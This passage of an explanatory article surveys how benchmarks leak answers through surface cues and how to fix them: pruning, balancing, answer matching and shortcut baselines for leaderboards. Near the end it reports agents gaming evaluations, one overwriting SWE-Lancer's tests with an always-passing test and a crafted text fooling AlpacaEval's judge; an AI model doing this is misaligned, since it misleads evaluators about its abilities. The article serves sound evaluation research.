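3. Remove the pair with the highest score, then refit the classifier and rescore the rest.
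4. Stop removing pairs when the cross-validated AUC falls to a chosen threshold.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC above the threshold.

The score of pair i is a sum over the features f:

b_i = Σ |β_f| × |d_if|, counting only features where d_if and D_f have the same sign.

Here d_if is the true answer's value minus the false answer's, divided by the feature's standard deviation. D_f is the average of d_if over all pairs, and β_f is the classifier's weight for the feature.

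In an invented example, the two features are the number of negations and the number of words. True answers in the whole set tend to have more of both, the standard deviations are 0.5 negations and 4 words, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.1. In one pair, the true answer has one negation and 6 words, and the false answer has no negations and 10 words. The differences in standard deviations are (1 − 0) / 0.5 = 2 and (6 − 10) / 4 = −1. Negation contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to the pair's score. Length contributes nothing because the false answer is longer, against the overall trend. The score is therefore 1.6, and it would be 1.7 if the two lengths were swapped. A pair whose false answer has more negations and more words scores zero, so it stays in the set and helps cancel the trend.

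With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. On this set, called TruthfulQA-476, the six-feature classifier's AUC is 0.528, down from 0.715, and its accuracy is 52.2%, down from 68.9%. The 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.503 to 0.557, so a weak signal probably remains. The AUC may also be slightly too low, because the method used the same cross-validated AUC to choose the pairs.

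Refitting after each removal matters a lot. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. But Audit-Prune doesn't find the largest possible set. It kept 536 pairs at a threshold of 0.56 and only 497 at 0.57, although any set that meets the first threshold also meets the second.

### Rankings and reversed answers

Pruning is useful only if the remaining questions still rank models sensibly. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models, from distilgpt2 to Qwen2.5-14B, on the full and pruned sets and found a rank correlation of 0.915. Random sets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the pruned set, so most of the reordering could come from using fewer questions. A model that had benefited from the cues should also drop in the ranking, so a perfect correlation isn't the goal. The models are mostly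 small and old, so the result is weak evidence of how the pruned set ranks current ones.

The 131 question-and-answer pairs with reversed style, described earlier, give a more direct test. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of the full set, of random subsets and of TruthfulQA-476, and measured how often each chose the true answer:

| Classifier based on | Full set | Random 476 pairs | TruthfulQA-476 |
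|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Six surface features only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on the pruned set significantly improved five of the nine classifiers based on language models, and none of the nine changed significantly on ordinary factual questions. Training on less data can't explain the improvement, because random subsets of the same size didn't help. But two of the five, based on Llama and BGE-large, still did worse than guessing.

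In the last row of the table, a six-feature classifier trained on TruthfulQA-476 still got every reversed pair wrong, even though the same features barely separate the answers in that set. The reversed pairs are so extreme that even a slight leftover preference for negations probably decides each one. A classifier trained on the data can therefore still use the cue when the AUC is near 0.5.

### AFLite

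Audit-Prune targets cues that its designers listed in advance. An older method, AFLite, instead removes examples whose answers a simple classifier can predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite for a set of commonsense problems, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely.

AFLite first turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. It then splits the examples at random many times, each time training a linear classifier on one part and predicting the labels of the other. An example's predictability is the share of the predictions of its label that are correct. AFLite deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest until the dataset reaches a chosen size or no example's predictability exceeds a threshold.

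On SNLI, the inference dataset from the first answer-only probes, filtering cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%. A RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the 33% expected from random guessing. The filtered training set was a sixth of the original size, but training on a random subset of that size lowered the full model's accuracy only to 88.3%.

The large drop may overstate how much RoBERTa had relied on shortcuts. AFLite used RoBERTa's own embeddings of both sentences, so it removed examples that RoBERTa found easy for any reason, not only because of shortcuts. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. Ambiguous or mislabelled examples are also hard to predict, so they may remain and lower both human and model scores.

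Le Bras and colleagues found better evidence that AFLite removes some real shortcuts. They trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a dataset designed to catch models that rely on shared words and sentence structure. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3% on one of HANS's three problem types and from 21.7% to 38.5% on another, while training on a random set of the same size lowered accuracy on both. Filtering made little difference on most of the other outside tests.

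Namjoo and colleagues ran AFLite on TruthfulQA and compared it with their own method at equal sizes:

| Pairs kept | Method | Six-feature AUC | Rank correlation with full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| 476 | AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| 476 | Random | 0.715 | 0.945 |
| 588 | Audit-Prune | 0.580 | 0.947 |
| 588 | AFLite | 0.640 | 0.975 |
| 588 | Random | 0.713 | 0.971 |

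Audit-Prune leaves less of the six-feature signal than AFLite at both sizes, but it was designed to minimise that signal. A fairer comparison would also use a probe that neither method had optimised against, such as the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that saw only the answer options. AFLite might delete a pair because of its style, or because the embedding reflects knowledge of the subject, which the six features can't encode.

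### Pruning questions that need no picture

Benchmarks about images and video have a similar flaw if a model can answer from the text alone. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to separate what a model already knows from what it can learn from patterns in the benchmark. They divide the test questions into five parts, fine-tune Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and test it on the fifth. The increase over the model's score before fine-tuning is the part it learned from the other questions.

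On VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, fine-tuning raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7. A model can learn patterns in the answers, such as that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, fine-tuning hardly changed the text-only score, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. MMMU's problem is mostly that its questions can be answered from general knowledge. A filter that deletes every question a model can answer without the images or video would treat the two benchmarks alike.

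Brown and colleagues then wrote filters for each type of VSI-Bench question and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The score of a video model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The benefit of the video therefore grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the benefit at 12.4 points. An automated procedure, which repeatedly removed the questions that a text-only probe answered best, raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

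The random control matters because deleting the questions that are easiest to guess is bound to lower a text-only score. On MMMU, where there was little to learn from the text, pruning 100 questions raised the benefit of seeing the images from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by random deletion.

### What pruning misses and what it costs

Pruning removes only the patterns that the chosen probe can detect. This is why GoldenSwag, the cleaned version of HellaSwag, was easier than the original for a model fine-tuned on the options alone. Some shortcuts also remained in VSI-Bench after pruning. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the video model's blind score by 11.7 points on the pruned version, compared with 18.8 on the original.

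Deleting questions can also create new patterns. If designers remove most of the questions whose answer is "2", a model can learn to avoid "2". Brown and colleagues did not rerun their probe on the pruned VSI-Bench, but they recommend doing so before any release.

Pruning a benchmark may change what it tests. TruthfulQA-476 kept all 11 questions in one category about locations, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics. The loss of superstition questions is unsurprising, since their true answer is often that nothing happens. The pruning is broad across the whole set, as Namjoo and colleagues say, because every category keeps at least one pair and the questions written to trip up models survive at nearly the same rate as the others. But one question can't measure truthfulness about politics. The pruned VSI-Bench is even more uneven. It lost 85.7% of its medium-difficulty questions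 about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released it as a separate benchmark, not a replacement.

The loss of precision is easier to calculate. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the standard error rises from 1.6 points on 790 questions to 2.1 on 476. This small increase is worth accepting to remove a cue that can shift scores by more. The increase matters most when two models have similar scores, or when someone wants results for a single category.

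### Balancing every cue at once

Balancing can remove cues that nobody has listed. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this for FEVER in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. In FEVER, a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. A classifier that saw only the claim was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label. Crowd workers had made many false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" were in refuted claims.

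For each original claim and its evidence, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second claim and second evidence that stated a contrary fact but had the same relation to each other. Crossing the two sets produces four items:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Roth is English | Roth is an English actor | Supports |
| Tim Roth is American | Roth is an American actor | Supports |
| Tim Roth is English | Roth is an American actor | Refutes |
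| Tim Roth is American | Roth is an English actor | Refutes |

Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. So no property of the claim alone can predict the label, whether that property is length, negation or something nobody has identified. RM-Bench similarly presents right and wrong responses in the same three styles.

The finished test, FeverSymmetric, has 956 items built from 239 originals. The leading FEVER system scored 81.8% on the ordinary development data and 58.7% on the new pairs, where guessing gets about 50%. Reliance on cues in the claims is a likely reason for the drop, but the new sentences also contradict well-known facts. A model that has learned that Tim Roth is English may struggle with evidence that he is American, even if it doesn't rely on those cues.

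Balancing each side separately also leaves cues that involve both sides, like the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI. In the Tim Roth example, a model could label all four items correctly just by counting the words shared by the claim and the evidence. The method is expensive because people have to write the new sentences, and Schuster and colleagues considered it too costly for training data.

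Designers who generate a benchmark by program can balance it much more easily. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 320 accounting tasks in which a model must find two relevant documents among twelve. Five document features served as cues: file name, folder depth, search rank, the position of the key record and file format. In the version with shortcuts, the relevant documents had the more convenient value of each feature seven times out of eight.

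In the balanced version, each of the 32 combinations of the five features occurs in two relevant documents and ten irrelevant ones per block of 32 tasks, so a document with any given combination is relevant one time in six. Balancing each feature separately would not be enough. For example, if relevant documents had either short names and shallow folders or long names and deep folders, and irrelevant documents had the opposite pairings, each feature could be balanced on its own, but the two together would identify the relevant documents perfectly.

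Zhu and colleagues tested a language model with several harnesses, the software that controls its instructions, memory and search. With the initial harness, the score fell from 81.9% to 15.2% when they balanced the features. That drop can't all be due to learned shortcuts, because nobody had yet tuned this harness on the benchmark. Balancing also made the tasks harder, because it moved relevant documents down the search results and key records further into files, while the model could still make only twelve tool calls per task.

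Zhu and colleagues allow for this by comparing each tuned harness with the initial one on the same version. The harness tuned with HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on the version with shortcuts but 3.0 on the balanced version. The harness tuned with their own method gained 5.3 and 23.1 points respectively. Ranking the two on the version with shortcuts would have put them in the wrong order for anyone who wants to find documents by their contents.

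### Rewriting the answers

Rewriting keeps every question, so the benchmark loses no coverage. It is safest when the change can't affect the meaning. Voznyuk and Grabovoy could replace line breaks with spaces without changing who wrote a text. Many of HaluEval's long wrong answers would also be easy to shorten. The 13-word sentence that places two skyscrapers in Albany could become "Albany", which is still wrong but as short as the right answer.

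Right and wrong answers matched on one feature may still differ in others, such as the negations in the two-option TruthfulQA. Le Bras and colleagues point out that a classifier may learn to tell machine-written text from human text, so using a language model to write better wrong answers can add a new cue. Having the same model rewrite both the right and the wrong answers would reduce that risk.

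Negations are harder to change, because changing them can easily reverse an answer's truth. Namjoo and colleagues required the false answers in their pairs with reversed style to contain several negations, and some in the first batch came out true. For example, a model asked for a false answer about whether ostriches bury their heads in sand can satisfy the style rules by denying that they do, which is correct. Namjoo and colleagues then added instructions not to negate the myth itself.

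The candidate pairs still needed several checks. Of 240, 179 met the style rules and 161 passed a second language model's check of their truth. After removing duplicates and checking the rest against written sources, the researchers kept 131. In 40 of the 111 pairs from the later batches, an automatic check flagged the rewritten false answer for not making quite the same claim as the plain version. The researchers kept these pairs because the answers were still false, but someone repairing an existing benchmark would also want the answers to express the original misconception.

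In a similar check of FeverSymmetric, two people labelled 285 of its 956 items without relying on the intended labels, and their answers matched those labels 94% of the time. The main argument for pruning is that it avoids this work, because it keeps only text whose labels someone has already checked.

### Asking for an answer instead of a choice

A model can't pick an answer option by its style if it never sees the options. Chandak and colleagues propose that the model answer each question freely, and that a second model, the matcher, then decide whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. The matcher's task is easier than an ordinary LLM judge's because it doesn't need to work out what is correct.

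To test the idea, they compared several methods with a reliable grade of the same model's free answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two graders each mark half the answers right, they would agree on 50% by chance, so agreeing on 90% gives a π of 0.8. On difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer, the results were:

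| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Test-taker judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A small model given the reference answer graded far better than a model hundreds of times larger that didn't have it. Multiple choice did poorly mainly because the model being tested often picked the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without seeing the options.

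Chandak and colleagues also had people grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. But the human graders also mostly compared answers with the reference, so the result shows that matchers are good at making that comparison. A wrong reference answer would mislead both the matchers and the human graders.

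Testing 17 models with free-form answers cost about the same in total as testing them with multiple choice, or less, because models wrote more when they had options to consider. The main drawback is that many questions have to be removed, because they make sense only with their options or have several correct answers. Removing them cut the data by more than half and shifted it towards science and mathematics, so the method has the same problem with coverage as pruning.

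Answer matching also makes the score depend on the matcher. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool a matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several possibilities. That risk is serious because a null model beat AlpacaEval's judge with a fixed text, though a reference answer should make such tricks harder. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher. Comparison with one reference doesn't work for tasks with many good answers, such as translation, summarising or programming.

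Answer matching repairs benchmarks for models that answer questions, but a benchmark for verifiers still needs right and wrong answers to grade. A matcher can help by labelling answers sampled from a single model, so that the right and wrong ones come from the same source. This would prevent the kind of leak found in HaluEval. Length might still predict correctness, though, and a matcher biased against long answers would put the shortcut back into the labels, as ROUGE did.

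## Which baselines should a leaderboard report?

A leaderboard should report at least five baselines: a random pick or the most common label, answer length alone, a small classifier on surface features, a model that sees only the answers, and a constant or empty response. All but the answer-only model take little compute to run. The leaderboard should also give a confidence interval for a verifier's lead over these baselines, because a lead of a few points on a small test may be luck. Few benchmark developers report either the baselines or the intervals.

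### Proposals for better reporting

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Twenty-nine experts read the benchmark papers, which came from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 32% compared models with people, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity. These figures are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correcting for chance) on the 46 papers reviewed twice.

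The review ends with eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative items, explain the limits of reused data, plan for test items appearing in training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's relevance.

Two of these recommendations come close to asking for shortcut baselines. Bean and colleagues suggest separately testing any other skill a task requires, such as following a strict output format, so that the benchmark measures only the intended ability. In the error analysis, they suggest checking whether failures are related to something the benchmark was not meant to measure. But developers could do both and still miss HaluEval's flaw. The separate tests would miss it because the task does not require writing or recognising short answers, and the error analysis would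 miss it because the flaw produces undeserved successes rather than failures.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. Under the checklist, developers should report statistical significance, the results of non-AI baselines such as human experts, and the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Six reported a human or other non-AI baseline, but only MLE-bench reported a measure of statistical significance, and only GAIA reported a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

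Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule that no one should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, what the developers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, systems should get a second score on that part. (Leakage here means that models may have seen the test items in training, not that surface features reveal the label.)

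His main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI released it in August 2024, then argued in February 2026 that it no longer measured the strongest models and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026, OpenAI found that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public set were broken and withdrew that recommendation. By then the top score had reached 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI did not publish which tasks were broken, so other researchers can't calculate scores on the valid ones.

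Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check at all. Shortcut baselines would be particularly useful there, because a company could publish the score of a length rule or an empty response without revealing any questions.

### An agent that does nothing

Tau-bench shows how much a trivial agent can reveal about a benchmark. Agents in tau-bench handle customer requests for an airline or a shop, following the company's rules. A program then checks whether the company's database ends in the correct state and, on some tasks, whether the reply contains required text.

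Some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the rules forbid the change, and refuse. The database should then end up unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. A GPT-4o agent had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

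The GPT-4o agent may have completed some of the 62% of tasks that the empty agent always fails, so it isn't necessarily worse than doing nothing. Separate scores for requests the agent should carry out and requests it should refuse would let readers check this, which they can't do with the single score.

Tau-bench also measures reliability as the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all k attempts. A real agent's score usually falls as k grows, but the empty agent, which does nothing, stays at 38%. Raising k therefore usually improves the empty agent's standing relative to real agents.

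Another trivial agent, which outputs everything in the database, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. It scores slightly higher than the empty agent because some tasks require only that the reply contain certain text. On BIRD, where systems translate questions into database queries, Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent scores 0%. That result is also worth publishing, since it takes little effort to obtain and shows that agents can't pass the tasks by doing nothing.

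### Five baselines

| Baseline | What a high score may indicate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick or most common label | An uneven mix of labels | Simple arithmetic |
| Length alone | Right and wrong answers that differ in length | A word count |
| Small surface-feature classifier | Differences in negation, hedging or formatting | Labelled examples and a little computing |
| Answer-only model | Telltale wording, or answers that are recognisably false without the question | Fine-tuning a small language model |
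| Constant or empty response | A scorer that gives credit for saying or doing nothing | One run of the scorer |

The first four baselines suit verifier benchmarks, in which the system scores existing answers. The constant response suits benchmarks in which the system produces the answers, and it tests the program or LLM judge that scores them.

Reporting several baselines helps identify the source of a problem. On HaluEval, a length rule does nearly as well as the six-feature classifier, so length is the main cue. On the two-option TruthfulQA, most of the classifier's signal comes from negation, which a length rule would miss. The answer-only model is the hardest of the five to interpret, because it may be using knowledge of the subject.

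Some benchmarks need additional baselines. If a benchmark mixes several tasks, a rule that uses only the task type can do surprisingly well, as it did on RAGTruth. If a verifier chooses among several answers to a mathematics problem, the leaderboard should include baselines that choose the shortest answer and the most common answer.

An empty response is better at revealing a benchmark's accidental flaws than its vulnerability to deliberate cheating. Most fixed texts scored badly on AlpacaEval, but the one Zheng and colleagues designed to mislead the judge did not. A leaderboard that uses an LLM judge should therefore test both a plain constant response and one written to fool the judge.

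### Making the comparison fair

Researchers should choose the heuristic, its direction and any threshold before they see the test results. Picking the best of seven simple scorers afterwards, as Li and Zhu did, makes the baseline look better than a rule a developer could have chosen in advance. A leaderboard can still show several baselines, but its maintainers should decide beforehand which one to use to calculate the margin.

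When a baseline needs training, all answers to one question should stay in the same fold (part of the data). Otherwise the classifier can learn from the question's topic. Suppose a model got a question about watermelons wrong in seven of eight attempts. If six of the wrong answers are in the training data, the classifier may learn that answers mentioning watermelons are wrong, which helps it classify the seventh.

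When each question has one true and one false answer, splitting the pair between the training and test data can make a baseline look too weak. If the true answer to a question about watermelons is in the training data, the classifier may learn to associate the word "watermelon" with true answers and then label the false answer in the test data as true.

The baseline should also use the same training and test split as the verifier. When the six-feature classifier outscored the trained verifier Lynx on HaluEval, only the classifier had trained on HaluEval's labels. Training the classifier on Lynx's data would test whether Lynx has learned more than surface features from the same examples. Training it on HaluEval measures how well surface features alone can predict that benchmark's labels. A leaderboard could report both results, as long as it labels them clearly.

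Finally, the margin between verifier and baseline needs its own interval. The earlier formula for the standard error of a small difference, √(d / n), where the two disagree about a share d of n items, becomes more exact if it also subtracts the square of the margin m:

√((d − m²) / n).

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of m. When a benchmark has several answers per question, researchers should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

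Giving each system a separate interval is less informative than giving an interval for the difference between two systems. Zhu and colleagues used separate intervals for BIRD's leaderboard and let systems swap places whenever their intervals overlapped. By that method, the 13th-place system could be the best, even though it scored 69.0% and the leader scored 74.9%. But both systems answered the same questions, roughly 1,500 judging from the width of the intervals. If they disagreed on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the 5.9-point gap would be only 1.1 points, and the leader would almost certainly be better.

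### Reading a leaderboard row

Here is an invented row for a benchmark with 1,000 test questions, each with one right and one wrong answer:

| System | Random pick | Surface-feature classifier | Verifier | Margin over classifier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 50.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% | +3.0 points | −0.1 to +6.1 |

The verifier scores 24 points above chance, and a classifier that only counts surface features scores 21 points above chance. The interval for the 3-point difference includes zero, so the verifier may be no better than the classifier. It could also be 6 points better, so the row doesn't show that the two are equal. With 4,000 questions and the same scores, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 4.5 points, and the verifier's lead would be clear.

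The interval depends on how often the two systems disagree. In this example, only the verifier is right on 140 questions, and only the classifier is right on 110. The verifier is right on 85% of the questions that the classifier gets right, but on only 48% of those the classifier gets wrong, about the same as guessing. The verifier may rely on the same surface features as the classifier, although some questions may be hard for both. This check requires the results for each question, so a leaderboard should publish them when it can.

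### Shortcuts for judging research ideas

*IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports baselines of this kind for a new benchmark that tests whether a system can tell which of two research proposals is better. A language model converted published papers and conference submissions into short, anonymous proposals. In one set of pairs, the better proposal comes from a paper that a conference accepted and the worse one from a paper it rejected. In another, the better proposal comes from the more cited paper. In a third, two experts compared proposals directly, and at least one proposal in each pair came from a language model.

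The researchers tested three heuristics for choosing between proposals: pick the longer one, the one that mentions more datasets, or the one that mentions more baselines (existing methods to compare against). A language model counted the mentions, so the last two aren't strictly surface features, but they don't involve judging the idea.

| System | Kind | Review pairs (1,580) | Citation pairs (827) | Expert pairs (100) |
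|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Shortcut baseline | 50.1% | 48.7% | 55.0% |
| Dataset mentions | Simple heuristic | 51.0% | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Baseline mentions | Simple heuristic | 57.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | LLM judge | 58.0% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| IdeaReward (Qwen version) | Reward model | 67.8% | 72.4% | 96.0% |

Length is useless on the review pairs, but testing only length would have missed a stronger baseline. Counting baseline mentions picks the right answer in 57.0% of the 1,580 review pairs, which is more than five standard errors above chance. It also beats 15 of the 23 existing systems that Xin and colleagues tested on these pairs, including all eight general reward models. They describe all three heuristics as close to random on the review and citation pairs, which understates this result. On the citation pairs, the same rule is wrong more often than right, so a researcher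 who chose its direction separately for each set could have reported 56% there.

Their own reward model does much better than the heuristics. On the review pairs, it beats baseline mentions by 10.8 points. The interval for that lead is widest if the two never make a mistake on the same pair, and even then it runs from about 7 to 15 points. There are too few expert pairs for precise scores (the interval for the heuristic's 69.0% runs from about 60% to 78%), but the reward model is still far ahead. A classifier that combined all three counts would be a tougher comparison.

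A proposal that mentions more baselines may have a better experimental plan, and reviewers could reasonably prefer it, so the 57.0% isn't necessarily leakage either.

Xin and colleagues also tested a shortcut based on authorship. In half of the expert pairs, one proposal comes from a person's paper and the other from a language model. The two versions of their reward model score 98% and 100% on these pairs, but the models might simply have learned to prefer human ideas, since some of their training pairs always treated the human idea as better. The researchers therefore built 60 pairs in which the machine-written proposal was better. Always choosing the human idea scores 0% on these, while the two models score 76.7% and 71.6%, so the models do more than detect authorship. The drop of more than 20 points may mean that authorship still influences them, or that the new pairs are harder.

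### Datasets for steering models

Shortcut baselines are also useful for datasets used to change a model's behaviour. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study steering, which shifts a model's internal activations towards a trait such as warmth. They average the activations for examples with the trait, subtract the average for examples without it, and add the resulting vector while the model runs. They created their warmth dataset with the help of language models.

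Subtracting one group's average from the other's keeps every consistent difference between them. If the warm answers in such a dataset were also longer, the vector could push a model towards longer answers as well as warmer ones. A test that measures how often the model prefers the warm answer could then be measuring a preference for long answers. Publishing how often the longer answer is the warm one would let readers judge this risk, and it only requires counting words.

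### Can a flawed benchmark still rank systems?

A benchmark with a shortcut may still be useful. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway.

A benchmark can exaggerate every system's ability and still rank them correctly. If a shortcut adds about ten points to every score, the ranking doesn't change. Pruning TruthfulQA to weaken its surface cues, for example, changed the ranking of models only slightly more than random pruning did.

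The ranking is unreliable when some systems can use the shortcut and others can't, as with RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the arXiv abstracts. Comparing similar models may therefore be safe even when a baseline scores well, but comparing different kinds of system is riskier. Anyone who needs the score itself, for example to decide whether a verifier is good enough to use, needs the baseline in either case.

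### Incomplete lists and gaming

No list of baselines can be complete. None of the five baselines would have revealed a flaw in SWE-Lancer, a software engineering benchmark that let agents modify the files containing its tests. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace those tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

An incomplete list of baselines is still useful, because each one shows a score that a system can reach without the intended ability. Finding a better shortcut can only raise the highest such score. A leaderboard could accept new shortcuts as entries, just as it accepts new models, and update the models' margins when a shortcut beats the current best baseline. Readers may take five low baseline scores as proof that the benchmark is sound, so the leaderboard should state which features its baselines cover.

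Publishing a shortcut could also teach developers to exploit it. For flaws like the one in SWE-Lancer, this is a good reason to repair the benchmark before publishing the details. Secrecy protects much less against length and formatting cues, because models can learn to use them in training without anyone's help, as RoBERTa did with line breaks.

A published baseline also makes crude gaming less rewarding, since a system that relies only on length will score about the same as the length rule beside it. But adding the shortcut to a verifier that already works can still raise its score, as in the earlier example with 200 answers. To catch that, a leaderboard needs a second, preferably private, test set in which length no longer predicts the label. Bean and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both recommend holding back some test items, mainly to keep them out of models' training data.
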